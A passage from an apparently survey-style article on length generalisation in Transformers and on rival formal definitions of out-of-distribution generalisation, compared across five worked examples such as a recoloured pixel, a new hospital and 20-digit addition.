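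That is right for the worst target in the class, but people rarely train networks on targets like "at least four billion a's". The result has been offered as one reason why experiments find only partial success, for example generalising from length 50 to 150. It can't be the whole explanation, because networks also fail on tasks such as addition, where a learner with the right bias can identify the rule from short strings. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) continues the search for useful bounds with more restricted versions of C-RASP, and still describes the framework as the most predictive available.

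### Simulating a long string with a short one

Exact agreement on every string is a strict requirement. In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) study approximate agreement instead. They ask how large the maximum training length $N$ must be so that two limit Transformers that differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on all strings up to length $N$ also differ by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$ on all longer strings.

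The proof uses short strings to simulate long ones. Suppose a network's output depends only on the proportion of a's. A string of a million letters with 30% a's then gives the same output as a string of ten letters with three a's. If two such networks agree on the short string, they must also agree on the long one. Most of the proof is devoted to constructing a short string that simulates the long one in both networks at once.

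For one layer and a fixed precision of $p$ bits, the required length is at most of the order of the larger of two terms. The first is $2^{p/\gamma}$, and the second is

$$\left(\frac{\tau L}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 |\Sigma|^6\, \Delta^7.$$

Here $L$ reflects the size of the weights, $\Delta$ is the period after which position vectors repeat, $|\Sigma|$ is the number of different symbols, $\tau$ is how far back the distance-based effects reach, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between different attention scores. Halving the permitted error multiplies the second term by four, and doubling the period multiplies it by 128. With 16 bits and a gap of 0.5, the first term alone is over four billion, though Izzo and colleagues suggest that much shorter strings may be enough in practice.

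They also give a bound for two layers, which seems to conflict with the result of Yang and colleagues, but their networks must respond smoothly, so that a tiny change in proportions makes only a small change in the output. A C-RASP program can output yes for 500,001 a's and 500,000 b's and no if one a is removed, which a smooth network with moderate weights can't do.

In their experiments, one-layer networks learned tasks such as averaging the symbols at every $p$th position. As the test strings got longer, the loss rose and then levelled off, whereas T5's performance collapsed on longer sums. This final loss was lower after training on longer strings and higher for longer periods, as the theory predicts.

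A bound on average error also requires long strings to resemble short ones. If the digit 9 appeared only in numbers of more than 20 digits, a model trained on shorter numbers could learn nothing about it. Such a change could occur at any length, so no training length would be long enough in general. Izzo and colleagues therefore assume that the mix of symbols follows the same pattern at every length.

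### A few long strings or many short ones

The length bounds above assume that the learner has seen every short string, or at least does well on all of them. The classical bound does give a number of examples, but it covers only the distribution they come from. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) combines the two kinds of bound for fixed-precision Transformers without position markers.

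One test task is to report whether every letter of a 15-letter alphabet has appeared. A random string of 15 letters contains all of them only about three times in a million, so a training set of such strings will rarely include a "yes". At 75 letters, about 92% of random strings contain the whole alphabet. A few hundred strings of this length give more information about where the answer changes than a hundred thousand short ones.

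The theorem generalises this idea. As a fixed-precision Transformer reads a string, it moves through a series of states and can never return to one it has left, just as a letter that has appeared can't later become one that hasn't. Let $C$ be an upper limit on the number of such moves needed to reveal any difference between the learned model and the target. If there are $s$ letters and each is equally likely, every letter causes the next move with probability at least $1/s$. A string of $K$ letters therefore completes all the moves with probability at least

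$$a_C(K) = \Pr[\text{at least } C \text{ successes in } K \text{ tries}],$$

where each try succeeds with probability $1/s$. With $m$ random training strings of length up to $K$, the error on random strings of any greater length is, with high probability, at most

$$\frac{s}{s-1} \cdot \frac{B}{m \, a_C(K)}.$$

The constant $B$ depends mainly on the sizes of the two models and their precision. Apart from the factor $a_C(K)$, the bound resembles the classical one for a class that contains a perfect function.

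If $K$ is less than $C$, $a_C(K)$ is zero and there is no guarantee. With two letters and $C = 20$, strings of length 20 are guaranteed to complete the moves with a probability of only one in a million. At length 40 this rises to at least one half, so doubling the length cuts the required number of strings by a factor of more than 500,000. Increasing the length beyond 40 helps little, so a developer with a fixed total number of symbols should use the rest for more strings. Henry and colleagues construct tasks on which the error is of this order, so the trade-off isn't only a weakness of the proof.

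They then trained ordinary Transformers on three families of tasks and tested them on strings five times as long as the training strings. As predicted, using longer training strings greatly reduced the number of training strings needed. The size of the target mattered much more than the size of the network being trained. However, they kept only runs with perfect training accuracy, and the constants in the theorem are too large to give useful numbers for a real model.

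The guarantee also applies to random strings. Almost every random string of 375 letters contains all 15 letters of the alphabet, so a low error on these strings is weak evidence about long strings that lack a letter. The guarantee doesn't cover a user who mostly sends strings with a missing letter.

### Longer routes on a map

Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, compared length generalisation with generalisation to another kind of novelty on the same task. They trained small Transformers from scratch to find the shortest route between two points on a grid with some streets blocked. Each model received the start and end points and had to write the whole route as a list of moves north, south, east and west, without intermediate reasoning.

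The models were pre-trained on long random walks over all the maps, which revealed how the points connect. They were then fine-tuned on shortest routes from a single map with 2,000 points. On the other maps, the models found a shortest route more than 90% of the time, as long as the route was no longer than those in training. They could not have done this without pre-training on those maps' streets, but they had never been trained on a shortest route there, so they had learned a method that did not depend on particular places.

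Longer routes were harder on every map. The success rate fell to 77.4% for routes of 21 to 30 moves and to 53.0% for 31 to 40. This may be because a long route gives the model more chances to make a mistake. To check, Tong and colleagues cut each long route into two halves, both within the training lengths, and tested the model on each half separately.

| | 21–30 moves | 31–40 moves |
|---|---|---|
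| Whole route correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Both halves correct when tested separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole route correct, when both halves were | 81.1% | 58.9% |

The halves became only slightly harder. Most of the decline came from routes that the models could solve in two parts but not as a whole. The models had already seen long sequences, since pre-training included walks much longer than any of these routes, but they had not been trained to apply the shortest-route method for that many moves.

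Neither reinforcement learning nor extra attempts removed the problem. Reinforcement learning prevented the overfitting that occurred with long fine-tuning, but never beat the best fine-tuned model. Sampling ten routes and keeping the shortest raised success at every length, but success still declined as routes grew longer.

Adding a small number of longer routes to the training data did help. When routes of 32 or 34 moves made up about 1% of the training set, success on 30-move routes rose to nearly 90%. Adding routes of 22 or 24 moves helped little, even at 12% of the training set, and adding routes of 80 moves made performance worse. This fits the finding that a few long examples can help more than many short ones. But with 34-move routes in the training set, 30-move routes fall within the range of training lengths, so the remedy extends that range rather than teaching the model to generalise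 beyond it.

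## Attempts at a formal definition

Researchers can define length generalisation exactly, but they have not agreed on a definition of the broader term, out-of-distribution generalisation. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) reports little consensus on what formally makes an example out-of-distribution, and Stavropoulos (2026) still describes formalising distribution shift as highly challenging.

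### What a definition should do

Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that the term's ambiguity may lead people to think they have made progress on out-of-distribution data in general when their progress holds only in limited cases. They distinguish transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Going by the names, photos with a recoloured corner pixel would be transformed data, slides from another hospital related data, inputs of a kind missing from training complement data, and computer-generated noise synthetic data.

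A definition should separate different kinds of shift, because success on one is weak evidence of success on another. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* distinguishes background shift, such as a new genre, from semantic shift, such as a new class of answer. It compares two ways to detect unfamiliar text, one using a classifier's confidence and the other using the probability that a language model gives the text. Across 14 pairs of English datasets, the two methods performed differently on the two kinds of shift.

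Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) found something similar for agents that learn by acting and receiving rewards. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* lists five things that can change: the starting situation, what the agent observes, how it carries out its actions, how the environment responds, and the reward. No method did best under every change examined.

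Someone who has the model and some data should also be able to check whether a definition applies. Wibowo and colleagues can label the changes they made, but they don't say how to identify an unknown change from an agent's data.

Finally, a definition should leave open whether a model succeeds or fails on out-of-distribution data. Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, complain that people use "out-of-distribution" to explain both good and bad performance. Defining out-of-distribution data as data on which models fail is no better. Lin and colleagues come close to this when they define out-of-distribution objects in pictures partly by limited or ambiguous visual evidence.

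Five cases will serve as tests:

- **Red pixel.** Every training photo of a cat or dog has a red corner pixel, and every test photo has a yellow one.
- **New hospital.** A tissue-slide classifier gets slides from a hospital that supplied no training data.
- **20-digit addition.** The training sums have at most 15 digits.
- **Harder problem.** A model fine-tuned on school mathematics gets a research problem harder than any labelled one.
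- **Paraphrase.** The training set contains "What is 352 plus 148?" and the test question is "Add 148 to 352."

### Different distributions

Under the simplest candidate definition, new data are out-of-distribution if they come from a different distribution than the training data. *Explanation Shift* (2023) states this formally for inputs as $P(X) \neq P(X')$, where $P(X)$ is the distribution of training inputs and $P(X')$ is the distribution of new inputs.

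A test set built from any of the five cases meets this condition, so the definition doesn't separate them. A shift from 50% to 51% cats also meets it, though this shift alone can change a classifier's accuracy by at most one percentage point. With about 40,000 photos from each source, a standard statistical test would usually detect the shift. The definition is easy to check with samples from both sources, but large samples will reveal differences that hardly matter.

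It also misses concept shift whenever $P(X)$ stays the same. Comparing the joint distributions of inputs and labels would fix this but requires test labels.

*Explanation Shift* also gives definitions that depend on the model. One compares the distribution of the model's predictions on old and new data. In the red-pixel case, "cat" and "cat XOR colour" each output 1 on half the red photos and half the yellow ones, so this comparison detects no shift.

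Another attempt compares explanations of the predictions, such as Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features that produced it. With red photos as the reference, the pixel's Shapley value under "cat XOR colour" is 0 on every red photo, −0.5 on a yellow cat and +0.5 on a yellow dog. Under "cat" it is always 0. The comparison therefore picks out the model that relies on the pixel. But it would do so even if "cat XOR colour" were the correct rule, so it detects reliance on a changed feature rather than error.

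### Outside the support

On a stricter definition, an input is out-of-distribution only if it lies outside the support of the training distribution, so a slightly different mix of cats and dogs no longer counts. *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) uses the term "extrapolation" for inputs outside the support.

Under this definition, whether generalisation is possible depends on the assumptions made. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) points out that the data identify the true function only on the support of the training distribution, so without further assumptions predictions elsewhere can be arbitrarily wrong. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) proves that, under a suitable assumption about the function class, generalisation is possible even if the test distribution is arbitrarily far from the training distribution by any reasonable measure.

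Adcock and colleagues' guarantee for smooth functions is an example, but their method needs an estimate of the region the test inputs occupy. They say that test distributions that aren't confined to a bounded region are much harder to handle.

Changing how we represent a new input can also make it more like the training data. *Learning to Extrapolate* describes a new input as a training input plus a difference. If training covers the numbers from 0 to 10, then 12 is outside the support, but it can be written as 8 plus 4, where 8 is in the training range and 4 is a difference found between training inputs. This helps if the true function varies regularly across such combinations.

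*Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) shows why support matters in practice. Networks trained only on the inputs 0 and 1 predicted well at those points, but their predictions in between varied with the random seed. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training inputs made the predictions much more consistent. The paper notes that the boundary of the support is precise only up to a network's invariances. If a network gives the same output when an image moves sideways, a shifted image is no harder for it than the original, even if no such image could occur in training.

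Nobody knows the support of a distribution of real images. One substitute is the convex hull of the training examples, which contains every weighted average of them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) defines extrapolation as prediction outside this hull, and notes that under this definition, high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when the training and test distributions are the same.

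Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 dimensions a new example almost never falls inside the hull. A simple calculation shows why. Take 1,000 training examples with 1,000 independent numerical features. A new example lies between the smallest and largest training values of one feature with probability 999/1001, and of all 1,000 features with probability

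$$\left(\frac{999}{1001}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.14.$$

The hull fills only part of this box, so a test image is even less likely to fall inside it. Nearly every ordinary test image therefore counts as extrapolation. Defining extrapolation by the hull also gives the wrong result for the networks trained on 0 and 1, because 0.5 is inside the hull and so counts as interpolation.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the result depends on which space we examine. In the last hidden layer of typical networks, most test examples do lie inside the hull of the training examples. Even there, closeness to the training data predicted accuracy better than membership of the hull did.

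If every training question has the form "What is … plus …?", the support definition also groups our paraphrase with a 20-digit sum, much as it did earlier with 52 plus 148. If we count pre-training on web text, both may have a small nonzero probability, in which case neither is out-of-distribution.

### Whether other data help

Geisa, Mehta and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning*, don't classify inputs at all. They let the training and test distributions be unrelated, and define learning by whether extra data improve performance on the test distribution. Their basic measure is learning efficiency,

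$$\mathrm{LE} = \frac{\text{expected test error without the extra data}}{\text{expected test error with them}}.$$

If extra data cut the error from 30% to 20%, the learning efficiency is 1.5. A value below 1 means the learner has forgotten something, as when fine-tuning on easy questions lowers accuracy on hard ones. Accuracy alone would not show whether the better of two methods made good use of the extra data or started with a better inductive bias.

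They also define two kinds of learnability. Suppose the learner has $n$ examples from the test distribution and $m$ from elsewhere. Let $R$ be the true error on the test distribution, $\hat h_n$ the function learned from the first set and $\hat h_{n,m}$ the function learned from both. A set of possible distributions is weakly OOD learnable if some learner, given large enough $m$, satisfies

$$\Pr\left[R(\hat h_{n,m}) < R(\hat h_n)\right] \ge 1 - \delta$$

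for every distribution in the set and every $\delta > 0$. It is strongly OOD learnable if some learner's error also gets as close as we like to the lowest possible.

Their example of the difference between weak and strong learnability uses papayas. Suppose softness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a papaya is tasty if its softness exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 0.6 on the buyer's home island and somewhere between 0.7 and 1 on the next island, where the buyer has no labelled fruit. The home rule is wrong about between 10% and 40% of the new fruit, which is better than tossing a coin, so the problem is weakly learnable. It is not strongly learnable, because the home data are the same whether the new threshold is 0.7 or 0.9, and no single rule is nearly perfect for both.

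When training and test distributions are the same, weak and strong learnability are equivalent, because boosting can combine many classifiers that are slightly better than chance into a very accurate one. According to slides from NeuroData, the research group behind the paper, boosting cannot make them equivalent when the distributions differ.

An improvement on average is weaker than both. Suppose the new threshold is 0.8, and the buyer's data come from an island whose threshold is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.1. The expected error is 40%, so the learning efficiency relative to a coin toss is 1.25. But half the time the buyer's error is 70%, which is worse than tossing a coin.

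The definition of weak learnability has a loophole because it compares a learner only with itself. A buyer could toss a coin when there are no data and use a threshold of 0.85 whenever there are any, without looking at them. This buyer's error on the new island is at most 15%, so the buyer satisfies the definition despite learning nothing from the home fruit.

In the red pixel example, whether the problem is learnable depends on which labelling rules we consider possible. If "cat" is the only possible rule, the problem is strongly learnable. If "cat XOR colour" is also possible, the problem isn't even weakly learnable, for the same reason as in the impossibility proof. Geisa and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theorem on when a learner can solve a given out-of-distribution task. They also leave computing time out of their definitions of learnability.

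### One distribution for each training stage

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, adapt the idea of a training distribution to models that developers train in several stages. An input $x$ is out-of-distribution for stage $k$ if it is unlikely under that stage's data in some specified sense, for example if

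$$p_k(x) < \tau_k$$

for a chosen threshold $\tau_k$. It is out-of-distribution for the model if this holds for any stage that matters to the task.

This helps diagnose failures. A programming request in an odd format may be common in pre-training text but absent from the fine-tuning examples. If the model mishandles it, the model probably has trouble following the instruction rather than lacking the knowledge. The same may be true of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, which Suresh and colleagues treat as one kind of out-of-distribution input. Our paraphrase can also be sensibly described as familiar from pre-training and new only to fine-tuning.

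Low probability is a poor measure of unfamiliarity. At a loss of 2 nats per token, an ordinary article of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about $e^{-2000}$. A string of 100 random tokens has a probability of about $e^{-1082}$ if the model assigns equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000. Any probability threshold that excludes the random string therefore excludes the article too.

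Averaging over the length of the text removes this problem but not a related one. Suppose a sensor's training readings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a faulty sensor returns only values very close to 0. These values have a higher probability density under that distribution than typical training readings, even though the sensor's output has clearly changed.

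Wang and colleagues allow other criteria, such as an estimate of the support. The user must then choose a criterion, a threshold and the relevant stages, and different choices can give different verdicts. Checking is also hard. Wang and colleagues call a stage's distribution fully observable only if a representative sample is available, and they note that one is often unavailable for pre-training data, especially with proprietary models.

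They argue that yesterday's news, 20-digit multiplication and an unfamiliar medical image are out-of-distribution for different reasons, and that the right responses are to look up the news, use a calculator and adapt the model. This is a persuasive case for separating kinds of shift, but their formal definition, a threshold on probability, can't represent these reasons. Long multiplication, for example, would need many exact steps even if such questions were common in training.

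### Two datasets and no distributions

Raginsky and Recht propose to drop distributions altogether. Nobody can verify, even in principle, that data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but we can compare two actual datasets. Let $L(S, f)$ be the average loss of a model $f$ on a dataset $S$. A generalisation bound in their sense has the form

$$L(S_{\text{out}}, f) \le L(S_{\text{in}}, f) + \mathrm{dissim}(S_{\text{out}}, S_{\text{in}}),$$

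where the last term measures how dissimilar the datasets are. The right measure depends on the learning method.

One of their theorems covers models that are weighted sums of features, when the method picks the smallest weights that fit the data exactly. Let $f_{\text{in}}$ be the model this method picks for the training data, and $f_{\text{all}}$ the one it would pick for both datasets together. With squared error as the loss,

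$$L(S_{\text{out}}, f_{\text{in}}) \le D^2 \left( \|f_{\text{all}}\|^2 - \|f_{\text{in}}\|^2 \right),$$

where $\|f\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. To find $D^2$, consider every model that outputs 0 on all the training inputs and whose squared weights sum to 1. $D^2$ is the largest average squared output that such a model can have on the new inputs. For a single new input, $D$ is its distance from the nearest weighted sum of training inputs.

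In the photo example, each photo has three features: the animal (1 for a cat, −1 for a dog), the pixel (0 for red, 1 for yellow) and the product of the two. The labels are 1 and −1. The smallest weights that fit the red photos are $(1, 0, 0)$, which is the rule "cat", and $D^2$ is 1.

If the yellow photos also follow "cat", the same weights fit both datasets, so the bound is 0. If they follow "cat XOR colour", fitting both datasets requires the weights $(1, 0, -2)$, which raises the sum of squared weights from 1 to 5, so the bound is 4. The learned rule is then wrong on every yellow photo, with a squared error of $(1-(-1))^2 = 4$. The bound equals the actual error in both cases, whereas the discrepancy bound was vacuous in both.

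However, $f_{\text{all}}$ depends on the new labels. We can compute $D$ from the inputs alone, but it is 1 whichever rule is correct. To get a guarantee in advance, we would have to assume a limit on the size of the weights that fit both datasets, which is again an assumption about how the new labels relate to the old ones.

The same calculation applies to addition if the features are the digits in each decimal place. A model trained on numbers of up to 15 digits gives zero weight to the next five places, so it ignores the first five digits of a 20-digit number. We would have to know how to add those digits before we could calculate how much the weights must grow.

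An i.i.d. assumption can be added at the end of the analysis, and the theorem then leads to a bound on the expected error that shrinks as $1/n$ with $n$ examples. Other results cover maximum-margin classifiers and losses that are convex or curve upwards near their minimum. But the theorem requires a model that fits both datasets exactly, and Raginsky and Recht say that PAC-Bayes bounds can't be recast in this way, which excludes the main guarantees available for language models.

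### A matter of degree

In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, Goel (shash42) argues that we should treat generalisation as a spectrum of how far a model can extrapolate correctly from its training data, rather than treat "out-of-distribution" as a yes-or-no property.

Language models usually answer a question correctly even if its wording is entirely new. Paraphrases and misspellings can still gradually reduce their performance, as the experiments with typing errors showed. According to Goel, developers who know only a description of a test can now improve a model's score by creating training data to match. But there are too many describable tasks to cover them all this way.

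Experimenters who control all the data can define degrees of novelty precisely. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), a model transforms strings of letters. One operation moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, which turns APPL into NCCY. Another moves the first letter to the end, which turns NCCY into CCYN. A test may use the same sequence of operations as in training, a new combination of familiar operations, a mix of familiar and new operations, or only new operations.

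Ordinary language has no agreed scale for the distance between two questions. Suppose the training question is "What is 352 plus 148?" "What is 352 times 148?" differs from it by one word but requires a different procedure, while "Add 148 to 352" shares only the numbers with it and has the same answer. A distance based on words would therefore wrongly put the multiplication question closer. A distance based on a model's internal representations might do better, but it would differ from one model to another. Where a natural scale exists, such as the number of digits, a graph of accuracy against distance is more informative than a yes-or-no label for whether a question is out of distribution.

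### The candidates compared

| Candidate | Red pixel | New hospital | 20-digit addition | Harder problem | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different distributions | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Outside the support | Out | Unknown | Out, unless pre-training counts | Unknown, because of pre-training | Out if training used one template, unless pre-training counts |
| Whether other data help | Depends on which labelling rules are possible | Depends on which hospitals are possible | Learnable if the possible rules differ on short sums | Ignores computing time | Learnable if meaning fixes the answer |
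| One distribution per stage | Out | Out if the stain is rare enough | Out for fine-tuning, unknown for pre-training | Out for fine-tuning, unknown for pre-training | Out for fine-tuning at most |
| Dissimilarity of datasets | Bound of 0 or 4, depending on the new labels | Input part computable, the rest needs labels | Large, because five digit places are new | No labels, so no usable bound | Small if the features capture meaning |
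| Matter of degree | One pixel away | Depends on the measure of distance | Five digits away | No agreed scale | Near in meaning, far in wording |

The red pixel example shows most clearly what each candidate definition leaves out. Under a definition based only on inputs, the case is classified the same way whether the true rule is "cat" or "cat XOR colour", even though a model that learned "cat" is always right under the first rule and always wrong under the second. The two definitions that distinguish these cases require information about the test labels. The research problem is hard under every candidate definition, which suggests that the difficulty may not lie in the details of any one of them.

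### Why one definition may not be enough

A definition of domain shift needs a distance between inputs or between distributions of inputs. It also needs a labelling rule that stays fixed, as pathologists' criteria do when slides arrive from a new hospital.

A definition of easy-to-hard generalisation needs an order on problems rather than a distance between them. The distance between school problems and research problems is the same in both directions, but only the move from school to research goes from easy to hard. The definition must also account for computation. Suppose a model learns to factor products of two primes, such as 21 = 3 × 7, and is then given one with 600 digits. The labelling rule is fixed and known exactly, and a short program could find the answer by trying every possible divisor, but it would take far longer than the age of the universe.

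Unlimited computing time would help with the factoring problem but not the red-pixel case, where the photos lack the necessary information. A definition based only on distributions measures missing information, not a shortage of computing time. Geisa and colleagues ignore computation when they define learnability, but they bring it back for continual learning, in which tasks arrive one after another, because a learner with unlimited resources could store all the data and retrain from scratch each time.

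Length generalisation falls between the two. Inputs can be ordered by length, and length complexity concerns how much information short strings contain. But adding longer numbers also takes more steps, so a network that has learned the right rule may still be unable to carry it out.

### The case for a single definition

The opposing view is that all these guarantees have the same form. Each assumes that functions with low error on one distribution also have low error on another, and they differ only in what justifies the assumption. *Help Me Help You* (2024) expresses this with a quantity called the weak modulus of transfer. If some function in the class $H$ is perfect on both distributions, the modulus is

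$$\delta(t) = \sup\{\varepsilon_{D'}(h) : h \in H,\ \varepsilon_D(h) \le t\}.$$

This is the worst test error of any function whose training-distribution error is at most $t$. The paper argues that the modulus already captures most of the measures of discrepancy in the literature. (A second version covers learners that also have some labelled test data.)

The definition works well on the photo example. If the class contains both "cat" and "cat XOR colour", $\delta(0) = 1$, so a classifier with no training error can still be wrong on every photo from the new distribution. If 1% of the training photos had yellow pixels, "cat XOR colour" would have a training-distribution error of 1%, and $\delta(t)$ would be 0 for every $t$ below 0.01. If a sparsity assumption leaves only "cat" in the class, $\delta(t)$ is 0 for every $t$.

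Length complexity also fits this definition. If every string up to some length has positive probability in training, the length complexity is the shortest such length for which $\delta(0) = 0$, whichever function in the class is true and whatever the test strings are. The definition extends to families of domains if we treat the domains themselves as the examples.

This scheme can also account for computation. If $H$ contains only functions that a network can compute within its time limit, $H$ contains nothing that factors 600-digit numbers. No function in $H$ then does well on both small and large numbers, so the joint error is high. But the time limit can change after training. The recurrent networks solved larger mazes when they could compute for longer, and a model with a proof checker can make thousands of attempts. We could define a separate class for each time limit, but that means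 adding the account of computation that was missing according to the first argument.

The common form is useful for comparing theorems, but a developer can't use it to determine which assumption is true. Stavropoulos notes that different papers give incomparable guarantees even for the same setting, and that nobody can in general estimate the joint error without test labels. Reweighting the training data to reduce the measurable part of the bound can also increase the joint error by any amount, and the developer can't detect the increase.

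A more modest solution is to describe each shift instead of defining them all. Farquhar and Gal provide a template for stating the scope of the shifts studied, and Wibowo and colleagues want every claim of robustness to specify what changed and when. For the slide classifier, researchers might state that the stain, scanner and patients change between training and use, that the pathologists' criteria stay the same, and that no labelled slides from the new hospital are available. For a model that attempts research problems, they would also have to state the computing time, the number of attempts and the method of checking answers.
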